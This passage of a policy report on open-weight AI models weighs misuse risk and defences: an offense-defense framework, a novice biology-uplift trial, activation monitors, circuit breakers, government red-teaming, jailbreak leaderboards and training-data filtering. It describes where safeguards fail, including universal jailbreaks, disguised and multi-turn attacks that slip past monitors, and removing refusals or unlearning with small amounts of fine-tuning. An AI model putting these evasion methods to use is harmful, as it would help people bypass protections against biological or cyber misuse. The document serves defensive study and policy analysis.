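In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but held back the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Many critics replied with arguments from software security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own copy to show that attackers could do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that these arguments depend on features of software that AI may lack. They proposed judging a publication by how it changes what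 attackers and defenders can do.

A publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another, or if they can't apply it. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the work but not to produce it themselves. Who is in that zone depends on what researchers publish. A scientific insight helps experts who nearly had it already, code helps people with less skill, and weights are most useful to those who can't afford to train a model.

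Defenders may also have known about the danger already. If a technology has only one obvious misuse, they learn little from a demonstration of it, but news of one hidden flaw among many can be valuable. The benefit then depends on how many people start working on a defence and whether an effective one exists. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, for which researchers have never managed to make a vaccine.

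Finally, the fix has to reach everyone who is exposed. When a company repairs its website, it protects all its users at once. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to a large building could work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locking system in each building, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

Software does well on these last two counts, but AI misuse often does badly because it exploits social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but using it could mean monitoring ordinary calls and sometimes flagging real people as fakes.

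Detectors can also help the people they are supposed to catch. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to train a detector on its articles. When they used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector then trained on many of them too.

Shevlane and Dafoe concluded tentatively that publishing AI research would harm security on balance "in a significant fraction of cases". They did not measure any of their factors, and they deliberately left out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress. Their reasoning also applies less to models that find bugs in ordinary software, though defenders may have little time to patch those bugs if open models soon match closed ones.

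### Who can repair what

Two differences between AI models and ordinary software weaken Anderson's symmetry the most. One is that nobody can patch released copies of a model, whereas the failure rate in his formula falls only because someone removes each bug. If a developer publishes a model after 10,000 hours of testing and then tests it for another 90,000, the newest version is ten times harder to break, but an attacker's old copy is unchanged.

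The other difference is that the victim of misuse is usually a third party. A bank that runs Linux can make itself safer by installing the fix for a bug that strangers found, but a hospital may never have used the model that a criminal uses to attack it.

Understanding a model may not help people defend against its misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Whether releasing a model helps defenders therefore depends more on what attackers use it against than on how many people study it. For example, a hospital can patch its software overnight, but developing a vaccine may take years.

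### Defences that carry over

Openness can still protect people indirectly. Researchers study one model, find a general defence and publish it, and other developers apply it to models they still control.

Anderson describes a precedent from software security, the history of stack overflows. A stack overflow happens when a program writes more data than it has set aside room for, and this one type of mistake once caused most of the vulnerabilities reported in operating systems. At first that probably helped attackers, who could write one testing tool and try it on many programs. Defenders then developed tools that found the mistake automatically or stopped attackers from exploiting it, whichever program it was in.

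A general method for removing bugs can achieve far more than individual repairs. In the program with a million rare bugs, finding them one at a time added about one hour to the attacker's average search. A method that removed 90% of them would lengthen that search from 1,000 hours to 10,000.

For AI, such a method might be a better way to filter training data or to detect harmful requests from activations. To develop it, researchers need models whose internals they can study, but not necessarily the most capable ones. A method developed on a small model may fail on a larger one, so developers have to test it again. Attack methods also transfer between models, and some that were developed on an open model worked on GPT-4.

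### Marginal risk in six steps

Theory can identify what matters, but it can't tell a developer how much harm a particular release would add. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating that marginal risk:

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
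3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The baseline in the fourth step can be an internet search, existing software or a closed model. A comparison with a closed model has to account for how its safeguards perform in practice, including their failures. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stressed that those six were insufficient on their own to show that open models increase the risk, but not necessarily wrong. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still lacked a systematic comparison with a baseline. It also warned that a comparison at the time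 of release can't determine how much harm will follow, partly because users can fine-tune the model afterwards.

Shevlane and Dafoe object to a different part of this reasoning. They think researchers should disregard whether similar work already exists or will soon appear, and should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That question addresses the problem Bengio and colleagues raised, that releases can each add little risk but together add a lot. Marginal risk is a poor basis for a rule that all developers follow, even though it is a reasonable measure of the effect of one release.

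### The steps applied to biology

Developers worry that someone with little laboratory experience could try to make a dangerous virus from its known genetic sequence. They could already find much of the relevant information online, but would still have to obtain materials and learn to work in a laboratory. Some suppliers screen orders for synthetic biological material, which is one existing defence.

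Early evidence that AI increased the risk of a biological attack was thin. In 2023 one group showed that an open language model could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic, but Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the same information was on the internet. They also cited two studies from early 2024 that found language models did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for an attack. Those studies dealt with finding information and planning on paper, and the models they used are long out of date.

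Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers.

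The participants had 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. They worked alone, without protocols or instruction apart from safety training and a short course on using language models. The five tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main outcome was whether participants completed the three central ones. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

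Four participants with AI (5.2%) completed the central tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of the other group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. AI users also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked.

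Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so it included the possibility that AI reduced the chance of success. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

The models often gave wrong answers in the DNA assembly task, and novices could not easily tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Over the eight weeks, participants who used AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

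The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. At the low completion rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A very large benefit to novices therefore looks unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a moderate one. One of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

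Hong and colleagues compared closed models with the internet and did not test open ones. Because the classifiers were off, though, the results suggest roughly how much help novices would have got from an open-weight model of the same ability. An attacker who held the weights could have got more help by fine-tuning the model on biology or connecting it to specialised tools. Trained biologists might also have gained more, since they can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are several generations behind those of late 2026.

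Vaccines would be a slow defense against an added risk, but suppliers can still refuse suspicious orders. The trial left out this obstacle by providing the laboratory and the materials.

That omission also makes the size of the risk hard to estimate. Suppose 1,000 people tried to make a dangerous virus. A 1.42-fold increase would add about four successes if one in 100 would succeed without AI, but only about 0.004 if one in 100,000 would. A trial that measures only the ratio can't show which baseline rate is closer to the truth.

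## What research on model internals has added to misuse defences

The participants in the biology trial used models without safety classifiers, but most people who use a leading closed model face several safeguards. Some of the newest safeguards monitor the model's activations instead of its text. Outsiders who studied model internals contributed to these defences, as we would expect if the case for open inspection is right. But developers' own staff did much of the work, and some of the most useful outside tests needed no access to weights or activations.

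### How an activation monitor works

An activation monitor, which researchers usually call a probe, uses numbers that the model has to compute anyway. To build one, engineers collect texts that people or another model have labelled harmful or harmless. They run the main model on each text and save its activations at one or more layers. If h is the list of activations, they look for a list w of the same length and a single number b such that

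score = w·h + b

is high for harmful texts and low for harmless ones. To calculate w·h, a program multiplies each activation by the matching entry in w and adds up the results. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score shows how far a text lies along it. The program usually finds w and b by small adjustments, as in ordinary training, but leaves the model's own weights alone.

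A real model has thousands of activations in each layer, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose harmful texts have average activations of (3, 1) and harmless texts (1, 2). A simple choice for w is the difference between these averages, (2, −1). At the point halfway between them, (2, 1.5), w·h is 2.5, so setting b to −2.5 makes the score, w·h + b, zero there. A new request with activations (2.8, 1.4) scores 5.6 − 1.4 − 2.5 = 1.7, which puts it on the harmful side. A request with activations (1.5, 1) scores 3 − 1 − 2.5 = −0.5, which puts it on the harmless side.

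The engineers still have to choose a threshold. If they set it at 0, the monitor flags the request that scored 1.7. If they set it at 2, that request gets through, but so do harmless requests that score between 0 and 2. Developers often run the monitor on a large collection of harmless texts and pick the threshold that flags an acceptable share of them, such as one in a thousand.

Long texts are harder to monitor because the model computes activations for every token and the monitor has to combine many scores into one decision. An average can hide a short harmful passage. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 4 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.9, which looks harmless. Using the highest score instead would catch the passage but cause more false alarms. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a stray high score, independently of the others, a harmless prompt has a 1%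 chance of setting off the monitor at 1,000 tokens and is almost certain to set it off at 900,000.

### A cheap monitor in front of an expensive classifier

Monitors need little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculated in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that a monitor reading every layer of a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with four billion weights, needs about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

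Developers can therefore run a monitor on every request and send only the suspicious ones to a large classifier. If the monitor costs m per request, the classifier costs C, and the monitor passes on a share f of requests, the average cost per request is m + fC. For example, if the classifier costs 1 unit per request, the monitor costs 0.001, and 5% of requests are passed on, the average is 0.001 + 0.05 = 0.051 units, about a twentieth of the cost of running the classifier on everything. The classifier still accounts for nearly all of the combined cost, so an even cheaper monitor would save almost nothing.

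The weakness of this arrangement is that the classifier never reviews an attack the monitor missed. If the monitor sends 95% of harmful requests to the classifier, and the classifier recognises 90% of those, the system catches only 85.5%. Engineers can lower the monitor's threshold so that the classifier reviews more traffic. This uses more computing power but causes few extra false refusals, because the classifier makes the final decision.

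Anthropic, whose staff wrote the paper, tried such a system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The monitor sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the classifier cleared roughly 99% of what it received.

The monitor also made different mistakes from the classifiers. On attempted jailbreaks, its scores matched a classifier's less closely than two classifiers' scores matched each other, and averaging the monitor's scores with a classifier's worked better than using either alone. This is good evidence that activations add information that a classifier doesn't easily get from the text, although the monitor also flagged more harmless scientific requests. Outsiders could not have built the monitor, because it needed Claude's activations. Anthropic's staff built it with a technique that academic researchers had published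 ten years earlier for studying what a network's layers represent.

### Google DeepMind's monitors for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Google built a misuse defence that uses model internals. The defence was meant to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's closed models, for help with cyberattacks.

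The main problem was that real requests differ from training examples. The team trained its monitors on 3,175 examples, most of them short, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. Adding very long prompts made training 22 times as expensive, so the team looked for a design that would learn from short texts and still work on long ones.

The selected design scores every token, takes a weighted average of the scores over each run of ten neighbouring tokens, and uses the highest average. Averaging makes one stray token less likely to set off the monitor, and using the highest average keeps a short harmful passage from being diluted by a million tokens of harmless code. The table compares this design with two other monitors and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the team asked to judge the text of each request.

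| Detector | Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | Harmless long prompts wrongly flagged | Attacks missed in long prompts | Attacks missed in longer conversations | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor using the average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Monitor using the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 38.5% |
| Selected monitor | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
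| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The selected monitor largely solved the problem of length. It did much worse on conversations that turned harmful over several exchanges, and on attacks that another model had rewritten to look innocent. The training set included only 41 examples of longer conversations and no rewritten attacks. The monitor also wrongly flagged 6.7% of short, legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, though Flash flagged 14.1% of them.

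Because attacks are rare, the team used a single error score that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The selected monitor scored 2.6%, against 2.0% for Flash, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Sending only the uncertain cases, about 8% of requests, to Flash brought the error below that of either detector alone. The margins of uncertainty are wide, and a developer more worried about missed attacks would weigh the results differently.

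These findings informed the monitors Google put into Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their study also covered only what users send to Gemini, not its responses.

Google staff built the monitors but drew on ideas from outside the company. Kramár and colleagues credit the idea of weighting some tokens more heavily to a 2025 study by Kantamneni and others, which used Gemma 2 9B, a small model whose weights Google had published. Another research team proposed taking the highest average over a run of tokens that year, and a third design that Kramár and colleagues tested came from Anthropic. Research on an open-weight model thus contributed directly to a defence that now protects a closed one.

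In principle, the outside researchers needed only activations, which Google could have supplied through an interface, but they were able to start without asking anyone. Google also didn't have to publish Gemini to benefit from their work.

### Attacks the monitor has not met before

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report better results from a monitor they built at the developer Reflection AI for its model Beam. They used over a million passages from long sessions in which an AI agent carries out tasks with software tools, and labelled each passage separately. Most earlier work gave a whole conversation one label, which doesn't teach a monitor to tell a harmful request from the refusal that follows it. Their monitor also carries a running summary of the conversation from one token to the next, so an earlier message can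 affect how it scores a later one.

At a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless sessions, the monitor detected 93.1% of harmful passages. A text classifier based on the much larger Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. Running the monitor on one extra graphics processor slowed Beam's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that testers had developed against Beam and estimated that the monitor would have cut their success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. This probably overstates the protection. They counted an attack as blocked if the monitor flagged it at any time before the answer ended, even though a user might already have read the harmful part. Replaying old attacks also gave attackers no chance to adapt to the monitor. Another language model supplied all the monitor's training labels, so the monitor may have learned that model's mistakes.

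Outsiders have done more to show where monitors fail. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained monitors on open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, and tested them on prompt collections left out of training. They cite earlier work in which monitors scored over 98% on familiar kinds of data but had learned to recognise trigger words and typical phrasing, and did not generalise to new data. In another study they cite, a standard measure of accuracy fell by 8 to 16 points when classifiers were tested on a prompt collection they had not been trained on.

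David and Fomin found a way to recover some of this loss that takes little computation. They added a short instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify it, read the activations at that point, and then removed the instruction so that it couldn't affect the answer. This improved detection in 22 of 27 comparisons, and the largest average gain for any one model was about four points. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped about as much as asking whether the message was malicious, except at the strictest thresholds. David and Fomin therefore do not claim that their monitor detects harmfulness itself.

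David and Fomin work for Zenity, a security company that built none of these models. Vetted access would have given them the activations, but they would have needed agreements with three developers to compare the models. Public weights also let other teams repeat the comparison. No developer had to release its strongest model, since the largest in the study had about 12 billion weights.

### Circuit breakers

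A monitor runs outside the model, so anyone who holds the weights can switch it off. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to train the model itself to interrupt harmful answers. They reasoned that attackers can word a request in endless ways, but the model has to pass through similar internal states whenever it writes a harmful answer. Training that disrupts those states should make the wording of the attack matter less.

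The method starts with two collections of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations. A program keeps a frozen copy of the original model and fine-tunes another. For each harmful text it compares the original activations h with the new activations h′, using the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(h, h′) = (h·h′) / (|h| |h′|)

where |h| is the length of h. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If h is (3, 4) and h′ is the same, the cosine is 1. If h′ becomes (4, −3), the product h·h′ is 12 − 12 = 0, and so is the cosine. Training penalises any cosine above zero, which pushes the new activations away from the direction that used to produce the harmful answer. For ordinary texts it penalises the distance between h and h′, so that normal behaviour stays the same. At first the program considers only the harmful texts, then it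 gradually gives the ordinary ones more weight until both count equally. When the finished model starts on a harmful answer, it tends to produce nonsense or stop.

In the first tests, the average success rate across ten conditions, nine of them attacks, fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. Scores on standard tests of ability fell by less than 1%. Several members of the team worked at Gray Swan AI, which sells AI security.

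Later tests by other teams were less favourable. In *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), circuit breakers raised the share of 100 attacks that Mistral withstood from 44% to 74%, but lowered it for Llama 3 from 84% to 65%. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) measured how often models answered harmless requests with gibberish, which the usual counts of false refusals leave out because gibberish isn't a refusal. With circuit breakers, Llama 3 gave garbled answers to 77% of harmless requests chosen because models often refuse them by mistake, and Mistral to 22%.

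Wertheizer and colleagues also cite evidence that attackers who can directly manipulate a model's internal numbers can get around the whole family of defences that includes circuit breakers. This is a serious weakness for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can do this. Both 2026 papers promote rival methods, so their teams had a reason to look for flaws in circuit breakers. Wertheizer and colleagues' own defence has the same weakness on larger models, where such attacks still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time.

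Circuit breakers may still be useful as one layer among several. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that they made models with filtered training data more robust to some attacks. The 2024 team also tested simple activation monitors on the same two models, with results fairly close to those of circuit breakers. On Mistral, a small neural network reading the activations cut average attack success from 80.6% to 14.3%, while circuit breakers cut it to 11.2%. The attackers in that test didn't know about the monitor, which made their attacks easier to stop. Anthropic's later system also keeps checking the activations while the model writes.

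This line of research depended on public weights more than any other work described here. The inventors had to change a model's weights, and later teams had to repeat the process on the same models. A developer could have let one approved team do this work on its machines. But the disappointing results came two years later from independent teams, who might not have got access to a model the developer had since replaced.

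Attackers benefit from the same openness. Wertheizer and colleagues generated attacks on 20 models and tested them on other models. Before they added their defence, 36% of these attacks worked on Mistral, though none were designed for it.

### What government testers contributed

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have had closer access to companies' safeguards than almost any other outsiders. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what the two bodies had found.

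According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of those safeguards, models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let them read the written reasoning of the models that monitor users, and switched off individual safeguards so they could test the others separately. OpenAI suspended account bans for the testers.

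The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, the company changed parts of its product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some classifiers. The teams met about once a week, and the institute tested the repaired version each time. By the end, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Testers could still find universal jailbreaks, techniques that work on most harmful requests in a subject, but only with sophisticated methods that triggered many alerts. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

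CAISI studied ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. It found two previously unknown security flaws that could have let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought other protections made the flaws harmless, but then combined the flaws with a different kind of attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

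Anthropic describes a similar case in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Testers had several early versions of its classifiers, documents on their design and known weaknesses, and models with levels of protection ranging from none to full. They could also see the classifier's score for each attempt, which showed whether they were getting closer to bypassing it. Anthropic lists five groups of findings, most of them involving disguised requests. It patched some of the weaknesses and used others to improve detection. After one universal jailbreak, it redesigned the structure of its safeguards because a narrow fix would have left them open to similar attacks.

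Both governments have confirmed the outline. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mentions access to non-public tools and details of safeguards. NIST (2025), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, referred to "concrete security improvements" at both companies. But most of the detail comes from the companies, which chose to take part and benefit from appearing open to criticism. The companies don't say how much longer an attack would take after the repairs.

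Neither company mentions giving the testers activations, gradients or weights. Charnock and colleagues' proposed scale puts unprotected models and visible reasoning at Access Level 1, and a classifier's verdicts at Level 2. The best-documented success of outside inspection is therefore evidence for vetted access to safeguards, but it doesn't test the stronger claim that examiners need to see inside the model. Publishing the weights would have helped these testers little, because many of the weaknesses were in classifiers, product settings and account enforcement, which aren't in the main model's weights.

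The collaboration continued after 2025. Cunningham and colleagues thank FAR.AI and both government bodies for testing versions of their newer system. Government specialists can also share knowledge instead of attacking the system. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier for nuclear misuse that the company built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and now runs on Claude's traffic.

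Some weaknesses are easy to find without any special access. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four leading models for FAR.AI by combining known types of jailbreak (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They called a combination universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five subjects, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even after experts put together another 500.

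Black-box testing was enough to show that two companies had left serious gaps, one of which had published the Gemini monitors six months earlier. The results don't show whether those monitors failed, because the test covered whole products and several subjects besides cyberattacks. For the other two models, Timm and colleagues could only estimate a minimum cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Deeper access matters more for well-protected systems like these, because testers who can see classifier scores or switch off one layer at a time can learn from a failed attempt. The report's recommendations to developers include adding monitors for a model's internal signals.

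### Inspecting the training data

Outsiders made an important discovery about misuse by examining training data rather than a model. LAION, a German non-profit, had published LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to online images with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the list included links to child sexual abuse images.

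Thiel could not look through the images because possessing abuse images is a crime. He identified those most likely to be explicit from scores that LAION had published alongside the links. Software then compared their digital fingerprints with those of known abuse material, and child protection organisations with the legal authority to do so checked the images. Thiel identified 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand.

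That is fewer than one link in a million. An auditor who checked 10,000 random links would have had less than a 1% chance of finding one, so a small sample from the developer would not have been enough. Thiel needed the complete list, which LAION had made public.

LAION withdrew the dataset as soon as the findings appeared. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, described in *Releasing Re-LAION 5B*. It had removed 2,236 links after comparing the dataset with lists from the Internet Watch Foundation and other child protection groups. People who had the old version could use the new one to identify which links to delete.

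The repair helped only where people chose to adopt it, because copies of the old dataset stayed in circulation, as did open-weight models trained on it. Thiel recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless someone had added safeguards. Publishing the list had also given anyone looking for abuse images a way to find some of them.

Public weights would not have revealed the links, because a model doesn't contain a list of the images it learned from. Before release, LAION could have had a vetted auditor check the whole dataset against the same fingerprints, which could have found the links without exposing them to anyone else. Many developers keep their training data private, so only their own staff or an auditor they admit can check it.

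## Whether protection can be built into weights that anyone can alter

If a model kept its safeguards after people downloaded and altered it, much of the argument over publishing weights would disappear. Researchers could study the model and hospitals could run it on their own machines, while criminals would get little more from it than from a well-guarded closed service. Developers have tried two main ways to make safeguards last: leaving dangerous material out of the training data and training the finished model to resist alteration.

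### Why refusals are easy to remove

A model has already learned most of what it knows before refusal training begins. The training mostly affects when the model uses that knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* quotes Jain and other researchers, who in 2023 called this kind of change a "wrapper" on top of the model's underlying abilities.

Teaching virology to a model that was never trained on it would take a great many fine-tuning examples, but it takes far fewer to stop a model already trained on virology from refusing to discuss it. According to the UK AI Security Institute, dozens of examples are enough to remove refusals, even against methods meant to prevent this. A company can also weaken refusals by accident when it trains a model on its own harmless documents, because that training does not reinforce refusing.

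A person who removes a model's refusals can share the altered copy with people who lack the skill to do it themselves. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in 2026 that removing refusals used to take time and deep expertise but had recently become far more accessible and popular.

Some researchers have tried "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase chosen knowledge from a finished model. It tends to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the erased subject.

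### Leaving the knowledge out

Fine-tuning can't bring back dangerous material that a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this idea on biology. They used a language model to list telltale terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. A program then searched the training data for those terms and kept, without further checks, every document with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the main collection.

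In the strictest version, the team removed all the remaining flagged documents. In a milder version, the team used a small classifier to review the flagged documents for the last stage of training, which contained extra scientific text. The classifier was trained on 198,184 labelled documents to tell threat-related biology from ordinary biology, and it cleared nearly half of what the word search had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

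The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. It then tested them on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also made a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

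Filtering didn't noticeably lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense, or school and college biology. But the team left virology and medical genetics out of these comparisons because those subjects overlap with the removed material, so a vaccine researcher might find a filtered model less useful. The developer of a closed model could solve this by giving trusted users a database of the missing material, as the team suggests, but the developer of an open-weight model can't choose who adds it.

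To test tamper resistance, the team fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. The table compares filtering with circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal states when it starts a harmful answer.

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breakers |
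|---|---|---|
| Further training on harmless text | Knowledge stays low | Soon fail |
| Further training on the relevant biology | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fail much sooner |
| Answer supplied with the question | Fails | Resist |
| Biology training, with the answer supplied | Fails | Fail |

The last two rows show the main limit of filtering. A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if the user or a search tool supplies it. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the right summary. Combining filtering with circuit breakers prevented this, except when the team fine-tuned the models as well as giving them the summaries.

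This limit matters more if the model searches for the right passage than if the user has to find it, since a user who can find the passage can also read it. Casper and colleagues note in their March 2026 survey that human experts search for answers in their own field better than other people, so a model without background knowledge may also search less well. They knew of no test of this on large models.

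*Deep Ignorance* also reports an attempt to make true information about biological threats harder to learn by training models on false versions of it. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores.

### The price of putting it back

In an announcement by the University of Oxford, Casper said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper was more cautious and conceded that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost of one such run at about $50, the price of renting a single high-end graphics processor for close to ten hours.

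That works out at half a cent per step. At that rate, a safeguard that withstood 300 steps would cost $1.50 to undo. To make undoing it cost a million dollars, a safeguard would have to withstand 200 million steps. The cost of a step rises roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so the same 10,000 steps on a model 100 times as large would cost about $5,000, which is still very little compared with the cost of training such a model.

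An attacker also needs training material. *Deep Ignorance* suggests this might be the real obstacle, because its harmless research material and test questions together cost more than $200,000 to produce. Dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But attackers only have to assemble it once, and can then share the material or a model trained on it.

Maiwald and colleagues tested a case in which the material is easy to get, using protein language models. These models learn patterns in the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Biologists use them to predict what a mutation will do, and developers usually publish the weights. The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, some on all the proteins in a public database and others on versions of it without viral proteins.

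Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size. Between the smallest and largest models, predictions of mutations in viral proteins improved only 36% as much with filtering as without it, although the margin of error was wide. For other proteins, the figure was 99%. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family the unfiltered models had learned best, so filtering may have less effect on other viruses.

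The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences. Restoring the lost performance cost between $47 and $79 in the most expensive case, which was the largest model. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. Several of the institute's staff worked on this study, and others had worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so the more sceptical result came partly from the organisation that had helped to promote the method.

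The protein study shows that filtering gives little protection against a competent attacker who has the missing data. Filtering could still be useful for chatbots, because practical knowledge about weapons is scattered or secret, whereas protein sequences are in public databases in a form that suits training.

Maiwald and colleagues mention a related approach that could suit trusted access. The developer confines knowledge of a dangerous subject to a small group of weights during training, then deletes those weights from the public version. The developer needs to train only one model and can offer the complete version to verified users.

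### Why biology suits filtering better than cyber

Filtering training data works best when a model can learn a subject only from a small and recognisable set of documents. This is true of much of the biology that worries developers, because it consists of precise facts about particular organisms and laboratory methods. A model can learn plenty of chemistry, medicine and ordinary biology without those facts.

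Filtering works less well on a model's general tendencies than on specific knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* discusses two earlier studies that removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than models that had seen such text. The paper suggests that filtering may remove exact knowledge but not a willingness to be rude or comply with a harmful request, because a model can learn these tendencies without special facts.

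Cyberattacks depend more on skill than on specialized facts. To break into a program, an attacker has to read code, find a mistake, and work out what happens if someone exploits it. Repairing the program takes nearly all the same work. Filtering the training data could remove manuals for malicious software, but a model trained on ordinary code would still learn how programs fail. A filter strict enough to prevent that would leave a model that can't program, which few people would want. Attackers can also give the model the target's code, so it doesn't need to have seen that code in training.

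OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss-120b supports this view. The model improved only slightly when the company trained it specifically on hacking exercises. OpenAI's paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the model's failures to managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches, rather than to weaknesses in security. Developers work hard to fix these problems because they also make a model worse at ordinary office work. The survey by Casper and colleagues lists as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive security.

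### Training against simulated attacks

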